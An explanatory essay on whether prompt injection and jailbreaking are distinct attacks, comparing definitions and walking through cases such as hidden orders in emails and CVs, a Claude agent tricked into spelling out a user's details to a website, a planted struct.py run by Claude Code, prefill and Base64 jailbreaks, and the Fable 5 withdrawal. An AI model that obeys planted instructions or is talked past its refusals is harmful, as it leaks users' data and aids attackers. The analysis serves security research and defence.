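# Whether prompt injection and jailbreaking are distinct categories of attack

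## What a language model reads, and where the two terms came from

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks that make a large language model misbehave by giving it text. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from a less trusted source as if it had the authority of a more trusted one. For example, an email assistant might open a stranger's message and carry out an order in it. In a jailbreak, someone gets a model to do what its maker trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a bomb. Many people use the two names interchangeably. Security bodies have tried to define them more carefully, but they disagree. Some treat one attack as a kind of the other, some treat the two as separate, and some say they overlap.

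### The context and its roles

A language model works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, adds that token to the sequence, and repeats. Text can affect the output only if it is in the sequence. All the text a model reads before it produces its next output is usually called the context.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, writes the context of an application as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩. The system prompt, s, contains the standing instructions of the operator, meaning the developer or company that built the application on the model. The user's message is u. The untrusted data, d, is text that neither the operator nor the user wrote as an instruction, such as a web page, an email or the output of a program. In a hotel-booking assistant, s might tell the model to discuss only travel, u might ask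 for a quiet room in Lisbon, and d would be the hotels' web pages. Strangers wrote those pages, and some of them have a stake in which hotel the user books.

Software around the model marks each part of the input. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role assigned by the application: "system" for OpenAI's own messages, "developer" for the operator's, "user" for the user's, "assistant" for the model's replies, and "tool" for the output of programs. (Most of the literature calls the developer message the system prompt.) According to Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell's *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), a user marker signals outside text, possibly hostile, that needs a response. An assistant marker signals the model's earlier output, and a tool marker signals outside content that the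 model should use but never obey.

The markers, however, are only more tokens in the same sequence. A conventional program can take different inputs through separate interfaces, but *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model holds all its inputs in one memory, with separators between them but no isolation of privilege. Whether the model respects a separator depends on what it learned in training. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers moved instructions from one role to another and often got the same output as before, which suggests that the marker alone doesn't determine how the model treats an instruction.

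### Who outranks whom

Model makers intend their models to follow an order of authority, which is fairly similar across companies. In OpenAI's version, root rules come first, and no message can override them. Next come OpenAI's system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that give way when the situation calls for something else. Tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. Anthropic's version, in *Claude's Constitution* by Askell and Carlsmith, names Anthropic, operators and users as the "principals" whose wishes its Claude models should weigh. Damianakis and Psounis tabulate the ranks across several vendors and warn that their table is a summary, not a standard. The ranks differ in places; for example, *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) puts conversation history above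 tool output, while OpenAI ranks the model's past replies and tool output equally and gives neither any authority by default.

This order contains two kinds of rule, and much of the dispute over terms depends on the difference between them. The model's maker sets safety rules, which apply in every application. An operator sets application rules for one product, such as a recipe app's rule to talk only about food. Where the two conflict, the maker's rule should take precedence. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, an operator allows a library assistant to print any book in full, and a user asks for the whole text of one. The assistant should decline and offer a summary, because the rule protecting authors' rights outranks the operator's permission.

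Another of OpenAI's examples involves data that has no authority to instruct the model. An operator asks the model to say whether a blog comment is spam. The comment advertises a digital coin and includes a line telling language models that it is not spam. The model should treat that line as part of the evidence and answer that the comment is spam.

Models would be much less useful if they ignored every instruction in d. Someone who asks a coding assistant to add a feature generally wants it to heed the project's instruction files and comments, and OpenAI counts this as authority that the user has implicitly delegated. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* makes the more general point that no message is inherently an instruction or inherently data. In its example, the system prompt forbids sharing project details outside the organisation, and a tool returns an email. The same email can be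 mere content or a request to share those details, depending only on the surrounding context.

A model learns all of this through training. After its first training on large amounts of text, it will continue almost any input. Makers then train it further, on conversations, to follow instructions and to rank their sources. Safety training teaches it to refuse certain requests, and makers often add external filters that check inputs or outputs. According to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), the ranking of sources also typically comes from dedicated training, and recent evaluations of commercial models have found it brittle. OpenAI concedes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, because training cannot cover every situation and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that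 lead it to wrong ones later. Askell and Carlsmith make a similar caveat about Claude. Refusing dangerous requests and ranking sources are therefore both largely learned habits, which gives rise to the suspicion that attacks on the two are fundamentally the same.

### From chatbot to agent

A plain chatbot returns text to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as search the web, run code or send mail. Wang and colleagues describe this process as a cycle of six steps. The agent receives the system prompt and the user's request. It may fetch documents from a database, and may reason about a plan. It then writes a tool call with the tool's name and inputs. Software outside the model runs the call. The result goes into the context, and the cycle starts again with this longer context.

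Each turn of the loop can bring in more text from people whom neither the operator nor the user has vetted, and the model's outputs are now actions, some of which nobody can undo. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, gives the example of a hypothetical email assistant. A stranger emails it instructions to find the user's password-reset messages, forward them to the stranger and delete the traces. A chatbot with no tools could do little more than repeat these instructions, but an assistant with access to the mailbox could carry them out. Willison thinks this danger explains why no such product had yet succeeded despite the demand.

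### Threat models, and what categories are for

The user is the victim in that story but the attacker in others, and nothing in the model's workings determines which role the user has. Security engineers settle this in a threat model, a written account of what they are protecting, whom they are protecting it from, what the attacker can do, and where the attacker can get in.

Damianakis and Psounis want to protect the policy under which an application runs. Their attacker cannot see the model's internals, knows roughly what type of application it is but not the wording of its system prompt, and may write hostile text by hand or generate it by machine. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and controls u. In indirect injection, the attacker is an outsider who controls some piece of d, such as an email body or a web page, and waits for the application to read it. Wang and colleagues,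 whose main concern is agents, note that the field generally treats the user's prompt as trusted input. That assumption is sensible when the user is the person to protect, but not when the user is trying to manipulate a shop's chatbot into giving a discount.

A team uses the categories in a threat model to decide which defences to build, what to test, and who has to act when something fails. These two surveys show the effect on testing. Damianakis and Psounis assembled 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets but left out collections made up purely of harmful requests, because such requests arrive with no operator's instructions to override. Wang and colleagues excluded papers on jailbreaking agents from their literature search, which left 37 attack papers. Both choices are reasonable, but they mean that a defence can look well tested against "prompt injection" without anyone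 having tried a jailbreak on it. The categories also affect who is responsible for a defence. An operator can prevent an assistant that reads strangers' mail from forwarding any, but an operator who rents access to a model cannot redo its safety training.

Putting an attack in the wrong category can also lead people to the wrong remedy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes this complaint about the comparison with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. David C reports that many professionals with web security experience misunderstand prompt injection because they assume it resembles SQL injection.

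### The naming of prompt injection

The posts collected in Willison's *Prompt injection* (2025) record how the name came about. In September 2022 Riley Goodside publicised experiments with GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Goodside asked it to translate a passage from English into French, but the passage was an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt instead. GPT-3 output the taunt. Goodside then added a warning to the instructions that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not fall for them, but GPT-3 output the taunt again. Putting the passage inside quotation marks in a fixed format worked until Brian Mastenbrook found an input that got past that too.

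Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in a post dated 12 September, and has since stressed that his only contribution was the name. Preamble, a company, had found the attack independently but did not publicise it at first, according to Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* (2024). Within days, users publicly demonstrated the attack on a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. They got the bot to reveal its instructions and to threaten the US president. The threat fits both terms, because users produced it by overriding an operator's instructions and it is the sort of output that makers now train models to refuse.

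Prompt injection is named after SQL injection. SQL is a language for querying databases, and an SQL injection happens when a program pastes a visitor's input straight into a query and the database runs part of that input as a command. The standard fix is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the input to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

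Goodside's translation prompt had the same flaw as the careless database program, because it joined trusted instructions to untrusted input. Willison first thought the same fix might work, with separate channels for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that OpenAI already offered a model with separate fields for the two, and that instructions placed in the data field still worked. In April 2023 Willison added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

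David C explains that a database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the separation, whereas a language model only has the next token. Marking the data or training the model to prioritize instructions tries to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it, so these measures make an attack less likely but don't rule it out. David C prefers to classify prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, an older class of flaw in which an attacker with few privileges gets a component with many to act on the attacker's behalf. Engineers can fix that flaw in classical software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) add in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the comparison with SQL injection understates the damage, because an SQL injection typically stays within the database, while a prompt injection can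 reach whatever the application has permission to access.

### How the label spread

The history of "jailbreak" is less documented. Chatbot users borrowed the word from phones, where it meant removing a manufacturer's built-in restrictions so that the owner could run other software. In both uses, the person using the phone or chatbot wants the restrictions removed.

In the early prompt injections, too, the attacker was the person typing. In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, which, as Brodt and colleagues put it, turns the user from the attacker into the victim. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, without ever using the recruiter's system. One poisoned document can also affect every user whose application retrieves it. By October 2025, 20 of the 37 attack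 papers that Wang and colleagues collected dealt with indirect injection.

Meanwhile, the meaning of "prompt injection" changed. Willison had assumed that the resemblance to SQL injection would make the term clear, but people who had never heard of SQL injection naturally guessed that it meant injecting a bad prompt into a chatbot. That is roughly what Willison calls jailbreaking, reserving "prompt injection" for attacks that depend on mixing trusted and untrusted text. Willison (2024) protested in March of that year that the two were not the same, and was still complaining in June 2025 that the term had moved away from its original meaning. Brodt and colleagues describe it as a catch-all for attacks on applications built on language models, whatever the method or result.

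Specialists were also unsure how the two terms differed. Sander Schulhoff, who ran HackAPrompt, a large public competition to attack models, wrote for Learn Prompting that jailbreaking had long seemed to be a subset of prompt injection, but that an argument on social media with Goodside, Willison and Greshake had changed this view. While writing the paper on the competition, Schulhoff had looked for clear, agreed definitions of the two terms and found none.

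## What makes an attack a prompt injection

Schulhoff found no agreed definition of prompt injection, but several precise ones now exist, with different requirements. Willison's requires an application to join trusted text to untrusted text. Another, from 2023, requires the attacker's task to displace the user's. Damianakis and Psounis require a trusted instruction for the attack to override. The three definitions nearly always agree on ordinary attacks, so unusual cases are needed to see what difference each condition makes.

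### Joining, displacing, overriding

Willison wrote in March 2024 that prompt injections are attacks on applications that "work by concatenating untrusted user input with a trusted prompt". Concatenating means joining text end to end, as Goodside's translation prompt did. If nobody joins trusted and untrusted text, Willison says, the attack is not a prompt injection. This definition is slightly narrower than Willison's own usage. It treats the user as untrusted and the developer as trusted, but the main example in the same post is a personal assistant with a trusted user, where the danger comes from incoming email. It makes sense to read "trusted" as covering whatever the operator and the user wrote as instructions.

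Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, build their definition from tasks. A task consists of an instruction and some data. The user wants the target task done, with instruction sᵗ and data xᵗ. The application joins the two and returns f(sᵗ ⊕ xᵗ), where f is the model and ⊕ joins strings. The attacker has another task in mind, the injected task, with instruction sᵉ and data xᵉ. The attacker cannot touch sᵗ but can alter the data, and replaces xᵗ with

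x̃ = A(xᵗ, sᵉ, xᵉ),

where A is the method of attack. The application now computes f(sᵗ ⊕ x̃). This is a prompt injection if the application "accomplishes an injected task instead of the target task".

Their running example is a hiring tool. The target instruction is to answer yes or no to whether an applicant has at least three years' experience with PyTorch, a programming library. The data is the applicant's CV. The applicant adds an order to print "yes", so sᵉ is "print" and xᵉ is "yes". The simplest A puts the order at the end of the CV. Other versions first insert a line break, tell the model to ignore the earlier instructions, or add a fake answer so that the order looks like the start of a new task. Liu and colleagues combined these methods and found the combination consistently effective in tests with ten models and seven tasks.

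With a definition of this kind, testers can check whether the application did the injected task, which is probably why the definition has lasted. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for evaluating attacks and defences, still defines the attacker's goal as getting the model to perform the injected task instead of the target task. It specifies that the injected text contains an instruction, which can appear anywhere in the data.

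Damianakis and Psounis define prompt injection in terms of a context ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is untrusted data. An attacker places text in u or in some piece of d, designed to make the model treat it as a high-authority instruction and give a response that violates the rules in s or the original intent of u. Formally, the attacker looks for the text that maximises the probability of a response R that achieves the attacker's objective O while violating those rules or that intent. If there is no s or u to override, they do not count the attack as an injection, whatever its wording. Their example is a well-known jailbreak that asks the model to play a grandmother reciting forbidden recipes, which has no instruction to override when it is sent to a model with no system prompt.

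The definitions also differ on whether failed attempts count. Read strictly, the 2023 definition covers only attacks that work. Damianakis and Psounis define an injection by how the attacker built it, so their collection includes many failed attempts. In the two competitions that supplied many of its entries, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. The difference in definitions matters little as long as a test reports attempts and successes separately.

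### An order in an email

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a stranger. The message contains an order to forward the user's other mail to an outside address, and the assistant does so.

This is a prompt injection under Willison's definition because the attack depended on the assistant's software combining the stranger's message with the operator's and the user's instructions. It is also one under the definition of Liu and colleagues, because the assistant carried out the injected task. In their notation, sᵗ is the request for a summary, xᵗ is the harmless part of the message, sᵉ is the order to forward mail, and xᵉ is the address.

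The phrase "instead of" causes some trouble, though, because the assistant could write a good summary and also forward the mail. A sensible attacker would prefer that, since the user would see nothing wrong. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish commands added to the user's task from commands that replace it, and both intuitively count as attacks. The 2023 definition covers added commands only if the target task is understood as "write a summary and do nothing else". *PIArena* has to be read just as generously, because the outcomes it mentions include advertisements and phishing links, which an attacker could slip into an otherwise correct answer.

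The order also meets the override condition, because it conflicts with what the user meant, even though the user never said not to forward anything. "Override" has to be read this broadly because nobody lists in advance everything an assistant should not do.

Whether the order counts as a prompt injection depends on its source and surroundings, not its wording. If the user types the same order, it is an ordinary request and not an attack under any of the definitions. If someone sends it to a bare model, with no system prompt and no other request, there is no trusted text to join it to, no target task to displace and no instruction to override.

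A model can follow instructions in retrieved text even when no attacker put them there. Willison reported such a case in June 2024. A developer had built a chatbot that answered questions by searching the manual for one of Willison's programs and adding the closest passages to the prompt. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a witty gerbil. The manual's release notes contained a sample prompt asking a model to play one, and the search, which always returned its nearest match however poor, had picked that passage. Willison called this an accidental prompt injection. It doesn't meet the definitions of Liu and colleagues or of Damianakis and Psounis, which both require text or a task that an attacker chose. But the model fails in the same way as in the email case, so it helps to distinguish the failure from the attack that exploits it.

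### Poisoned text that the user pastes in

Suppose a user copies an article from a website into a chat window and asks for a summary. The article contains an instruction in white text on a white background, which the user didn't notice. Liu and colleagues mention the same trick in CVs, where the hidden line reappears when software converts the document to text.

This case clearly fits their definition of prompt injection. The user supplied both the instruction and the data, and the attacker had altered the data. It makes no difference that the data came through the chat window. The case also fits Willison's definition if the user's request counts as trusted text, although it is odd that the victim joined the trusted and untrusted text by hand. Taken literally, Willison's definition makes the answer depend on whether the chatbot has a developer's prompt for the article to join, which seems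 irrelevant to what happened.

Damianakis and Psounis would also count it as an injection, but it only partly fits their description of a direct injection, in which the hostile text is in u and the attacker is the user. Here the text is in u, but the attacker is a stranger. Their table of authority suggests a way to resolve this, since it gives text quoted inside a user's message no authority, the same as a web page or an uploaded file. "Indirect" is the more useful label because the user is the victim and someone else planted the text.

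This case is harder for the model to recognize than it is to classify under the definitions. Chat software usually marks the whole message as the user's, so the model has to work out from the wording which parts the user wrote and which the user pasted. Sometimes this is impossible. If the user pastes the article without a request into a chatbot with no system prompt, nothing in the context shows that the order came from someone else. The context contains no trusted text separate from the attacker's and no stated task, so the order can override only the user's unspoken intention. A model that obeyed would be ranking its sources correctly given the text it could read, so it is hard to see what the model did wrong, even though the attacker fooled the user.

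### False statements with no order

In the hiring tool example, the applicant could falsely write "five years of PyTorch" instead of adding an order. The model would answer yes, just as it would have with the injected order, but most people would call this lying on a CV. Similarly, a kettle seller's web page might falsely report that a rival's kettle is a fire hazard, and an agent told to buy the safest kettle would then buy the seller's.

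Taken literally, Willison's definition makes both of these prompt injections, because the application combined untrusted text with trusted text and the deception depended on that combination. This reading is too broad, since any lie in any document a model reads would count as a prompt injection.

The 2023 paper can be read either way on whether a dishonest CV is a prompt injection. Its threat model lets the attacker insert instructions or data, and lets the injected task be the same as the target task. One could therefore set sᵉ equal to sᵗ, let xᵉ be the dishonest CV, and claim that the definition fits. But Liu and colleagues also say that a "prompt" is an instruction, alone or with data, and "not bare data", and that an injection inserts a prompt. This remark seems the better guide to their intent, because without it an "injected task" would be hard to tell from a wrong answer.

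Damianakis and Psounis hold that every injection gives an instruction, so a false statement alone is not an injection. The instruction need not be phrased as a command, however. One technique they describe, indirect phrasing, words orders as descriptions, such as "assistants that handle this inbox send the meeting notes to" a certain address. A model that acts on this sentence follows it as a rule for its own behavior. They also describe EchoLeak, an attack that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker's email phrased its instructions as routine steps for the human recipient, but Copilot acted on them.

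Attacks often combine a false claim with an instruction. In another of their examples, the text contains a false claim that an outside address is the user's registered backup address, along with an instruction to send the notes there. This is an injection supported by a lie. If the text contained only the false claim, and the user had already told the assistant to send all notes to the backup address, the notes would still go to the attacker, but the assistant would be following only the user's instruction.

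Real attacks can fall close to this line. In July 2026 Willison described one that Ayush Paul had built against the Claude chatbot. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared as links on a page it had already opened. Paul made a site with a false notice that it was protected against abuse and that AI assistants had to identify their users by browsing to the user's profile one letter at a time. Claude followed the site's links and so spelled out the user's name, home city and employer to the site. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found on pages it has opened.

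Paul's notice gave directions, and Claude followed them, so the attack is an injection under all three definitions. But the false claim about identification was much of the reason Claude complied. If the site had stated only that claim and displayed the alphabetical links, a capable agent might have worked out the rest. The attacker would then have obtained the same private details through deception, without giving any instructions.

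It is hard to estimate how common pure deception is. Damianakis and Psounis found manipulation of the instruction itself in 99.2% of the 4,663 attack templates they labelled from benchmarks, and in all thirteen public incidents they analysed. These figures do not establish that attackers nearly always rely on orders, because the researchers assumed that every injection contains an instruction and assigned this label to any that fit no other class. Their scheme did not cover attacks that relied only on false statements.

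### The confused environment

In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model in "auto mode". In this mode a classifier determines which actions the agent may take, so the user does not have to approve each one. The user in Rehberger's attack made a harmless request, asking the agent to summarise a website.

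According to Willison, Rehberger tricked the agent into downloading and unpacking an archive, then running some code in the same folder. The code imported Python's standard base64 module, which needs another standard module called struct. The archive contained a file named struct.py, which Python loaded in place of the real module, and this ran the attacker's program. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

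Willison first discussed this on 27 August as a failure of protection against prompt injection. A commenter, hyperpape, objected that the model had never followed a malicious instruction from the website. Three days later Willison agreed and called it "more of a confused environment attack", in which the agent's environment leads to the exploit.

Willison's definition, as written, would count the attack as prompt injection because an application had joined text from an untrusted site to trusted instructions. His revised judgment also requires the model to follow an instruction that came in with the untrusted text, a requirement the 2024 post left implicit.

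The 2023 definition is less clear about this case. It depends on what the *application* accomplishes, and the agent and its Python interpreter did run the attacker's program. But the formalism describes an instruction sᵉ that reaches the model as part of its input and changes its output. The code in struct.py was an instruction to Python and would have worked even if the model had never read it, so under the formalism this is not an injection. It is clearly not one under Damianakis and Psounis's definition, because the model did not treat the attacker's text as an instruction. The older "confused deputy" class, in which David C puts prompt injection, is broad enough to include it.

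The classification affects how to read test results. Earlier that month, Anthropic had made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans and had reported an outside evaluation of its latest models in that mode. None of the 720 attempts succeeded across 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios. Rehberger's result doesn't contradict that evaluation, because the tests measured something else. But a user would have been wrong to conclude from the evaluation that Claude Code was safe to point at a hostile website.

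### Which condition does the work

One way to find the working condition is to imagine a model that ranks its sources perfectly, so it never follows an instruction from untrusted data unless someone with authority has told it to. This model would ignore the instruction in the email, and it would ignore the one in the pasted article if it could tell that the user had pasted it. But it would still say yes to the dishonest CV, and the planted struct.py would still run. Preventing those attacks requires checking the CV's facts and inspecting the working directory, and ranking instructions does neither.

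These cases differ in whether the model follows text as an instruction with more authority than its source has. The definition from Damianakis and Psounis includes this condition when it requires the model to treat the attacker's text as a high-authority instruction. Their override condition rules out fewer cases than its prominence suggests. It requires that there be someone for the attacker to outrank, which excludes attacks on a bare model, but a deployed agent nearly always has a system prompt and a user's request, so the condition is nearly always met. The joining of trusted and untrusted text makes injection possible, but it rules out even fewer cases, because an application joins them every time it reads an email, hostile or not. The displaced task is best seen as evidence of injection that a tester can observe.

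Whether an attack is a prompt injection depends on authority as well as on the confusion of instructions with data. In March 2025 Willison gave an OpenAI speech model a script with a stage direction to whisper the next line. The model sometimes whispered the line and sometimes read part of the direction aloud. It did not reliably separate the instruction from the text to be read, but the same person had supplied both, so no one gained authority they lacked.

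This condition is hard to check because it concerns how the model treated a piece of text, and an observer sees only what the model did. If an assistant forwards someone's mail, the observer can't tell from that alone whether it obeyed an order or believed a false claim. A tester can sometimes find out by removing the order, keeping the false claim and running the attack again. The condition also doesn't specify how much authority a given text should have. Willison imagines a software package whose setup notes include an instruction to install a second package, which steals data. A stranger wrote the instruction, but users generally want a coding agent to follow setup notes.

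## What makes an attack a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to break its maker's safety rules, by producing an output or taking an action that the maker trained it to refuse. Unlike prompt injection, it doesn't need a second author. A person using a model directly, with no operator or third-party document involved, can still try to get it to explain how to build a bomb.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, also define jailbreaking by what the attacker wants. The jailbreaker, typically the user, wants content that the model's safety training prohibits. The same technique can be used for either attack. Hofer and colleagues took a method built for jailbreaking, in which one model writes attack texts and another scores them to select the promising ones, and used it for prompt injection against agents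 that handle email and bank accounts. It hijacked agents running on a small open model in 45.2% of attempts.

Defining a jailbreak by "prohibited content" is too narrow for an agent, which can break a safety rule by attacking a server without writing anything objectionable. A definition based on what a model is "trained to refuse" also has to cover filters, some of which are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests or replies. A user who tricks the classifier has bypassed the maker's safety rules, even if the model behind it would have answered the request anyway.

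In another respect, the definition is narrower than everyday usage, which counts getting a chatbot to reveal its system prompt as a jailbreak. Anthropic leaves this out of its scheme for rating jailbreaks because it sees no cybersecurity risk there, and it publishes its own system prompts anyway.

### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers two explanations for why jailbreaks work, the first of which it calls competing objectives. An attacker can write a request that brings a model's training to continue text and follow instructions into conflict with its training to refuse. For example, the attacker tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. After that opening, a refusal is an unlikely continuation.

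The second explanation, mismatched generalisation, is that a model learns its abilities from a far wider range of text than its safety training covers. A large model may be able to read a request written in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits, although few of the examples that taught it to refuse were written that way. Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on both explanations and tried them on GPT-4 and an early Claude model. For every request in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests, at least one attack worked. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to solve the problem, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training may have missed.

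Later evidence supports the first explanation. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models sometimes gave harmful answers when a developer wrote the start of the reply as if the model had already begun to comply (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic removed the ability to write the start of a reply from its 4.6 models. But Haiku 4.5, an older and weaker model, still had this feature in 2026, and researchers used it to make Haiku copy out the hidden reasoning of stronger Claude models.

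The 2023 account doesn't neatly cover a result from Ye and colleagues. They took a request for help making an illegal drug and added a passage in the style of a model's private reasoning, citing an invented policy with an absurd exception. An open model from OpenAI could then comply. When they reworded such passages to sound less like a model's reasoning but kept the meaning, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Such a large effect from style suggests that the models partly mistook the passage for their own thinking, which is an error about where text came from, although one could also call it mismatched generalisation on the grounds that safety training contained few forged thoughts.

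Filters have not eliminated jailbreaks. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concedes that unusual prompts can trick its classifiers too, and that probably no model can fully resist jailbreaks. If so, it makes more sense to ask how much a jailbreak costs than whether one exists. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, takes this approach, ranking four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

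### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a universal jailbreak as a method that "can very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and so unlock a wide range of abilities. A narrow jailbreak elicits particular information in particular circumstances. Anthropic later distinguished a third group, minor jailbreaks, which get the model to do something that the filters block only as a precaution.

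The term "universal" does not yet have a settled meaning. Hofer and colleagues call an injection universal if one text works whatever task the user has set, which is a different kind of breadth from a universal jailbreak's. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic and its partners are still looking for a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

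Breadth is only part of severity. Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily someone could learn of them. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first measure rates 0 overall, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw would have rated highly before any other tool could find it. The same jailbreak rates 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. The scale measures danger, so an attack can rate 0 and still be a jailbreak.

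Developers have an interest in low severity ratings for jailbreaks. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that companies listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity and don't promise to act.

### Models that refuse nothing

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, meaning one whose maker has published its trained parameters. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that fairly light retraining can weaken or remove a model's refusals, and that uncensored versions circulate in underground communities. If a user asks one of these versions for ransomware and gets it, the harm may be serious, but nobody has jailbroken the model, because there was no refusal to defeat. Whoever removed the refusals did defeat the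 maker's safety rules, but by altering the model rather than by giving it text. The maker's licence may still forbid ransomware, but a user can break a licence term without getting past any safeguard.

An uncensored model has no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass, but it remains open to prompt injection. If someone built an email assistant on one, a stranger's message could hijack it just as it could hijack any other assistant. Conversely, the grandmother role-play can jailbreak a bare model, which has no surrounding application for an injection to hijack. Each attack can occur where the other cannot, which is a good reason not to treat either as a kind of the other.

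### Rewording a request, or splitting it

Suppose a model refuses to write a phishing email but agrees when the user says it is a sample for staff training. If the model's developer wants it to help trainers, both responses were right given the information it had, and a trainer who told the truth has not attacked the model.

A liar who makes the same claim gets the same email. Whether that is a jailbreak depends on the rule. If the rule allows samples for anyone who gives a plausible reason, the model followed it but was deceived by the user, as a hiring tool is by a dishonest CV. Makers generally intend their models to refuse requests for bomb instructions whatever reason the user gives, so a model that accepts a reason has broken its rules. Anthropic faces this problem with penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a system with its owner's permission. Only the person's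 identity and authorisation separate this from crime, and the model can't check either. Anthropic blocks such work in its most capable public model until it can better limit access to people it knows.

A model sometimes refuses a harmless question by mistake, and a user who rephrases the question until the model answers has worked around that mistake.

A harmful goal split into harmless requests is harder to classify. A thief who wants a fake bank website could ask for a login page in one conversation, a polite security notice in another, and advice on sending bulk email in a third. No single reply breaks a rule. If all three requests came in one conversation that named the bank, the model would have evidence of the goal, and its maker could reasonably train it to stop. Getting it to continue would then be a jailbreak. In separate conversations the model lacks that evidence, so "misuse" describes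 the attack more accurately than "jailbreak". The maker can still look for the pattern afterwards, as Anthropic does when it analyses past use.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, two of the world's most capable models went offline because of a dispute over a reworded request. Anthropic had released them, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both were built on the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that blocked many cybersecurity requests, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work.

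Within days, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a way past those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June and then to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat that it did not describe, but an official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model.

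That evening Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent a letter forbidding Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason for the order was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Unnamed officials connected the order to the jailbreak, saying that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Herrera and Nolan report. One official complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had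 known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had not refused to resolve the issue, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. In July Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

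On 12 June, Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It said someone had essentially asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of work, and that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop new releases across the industry. On 30 June, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Haiku 4.5.

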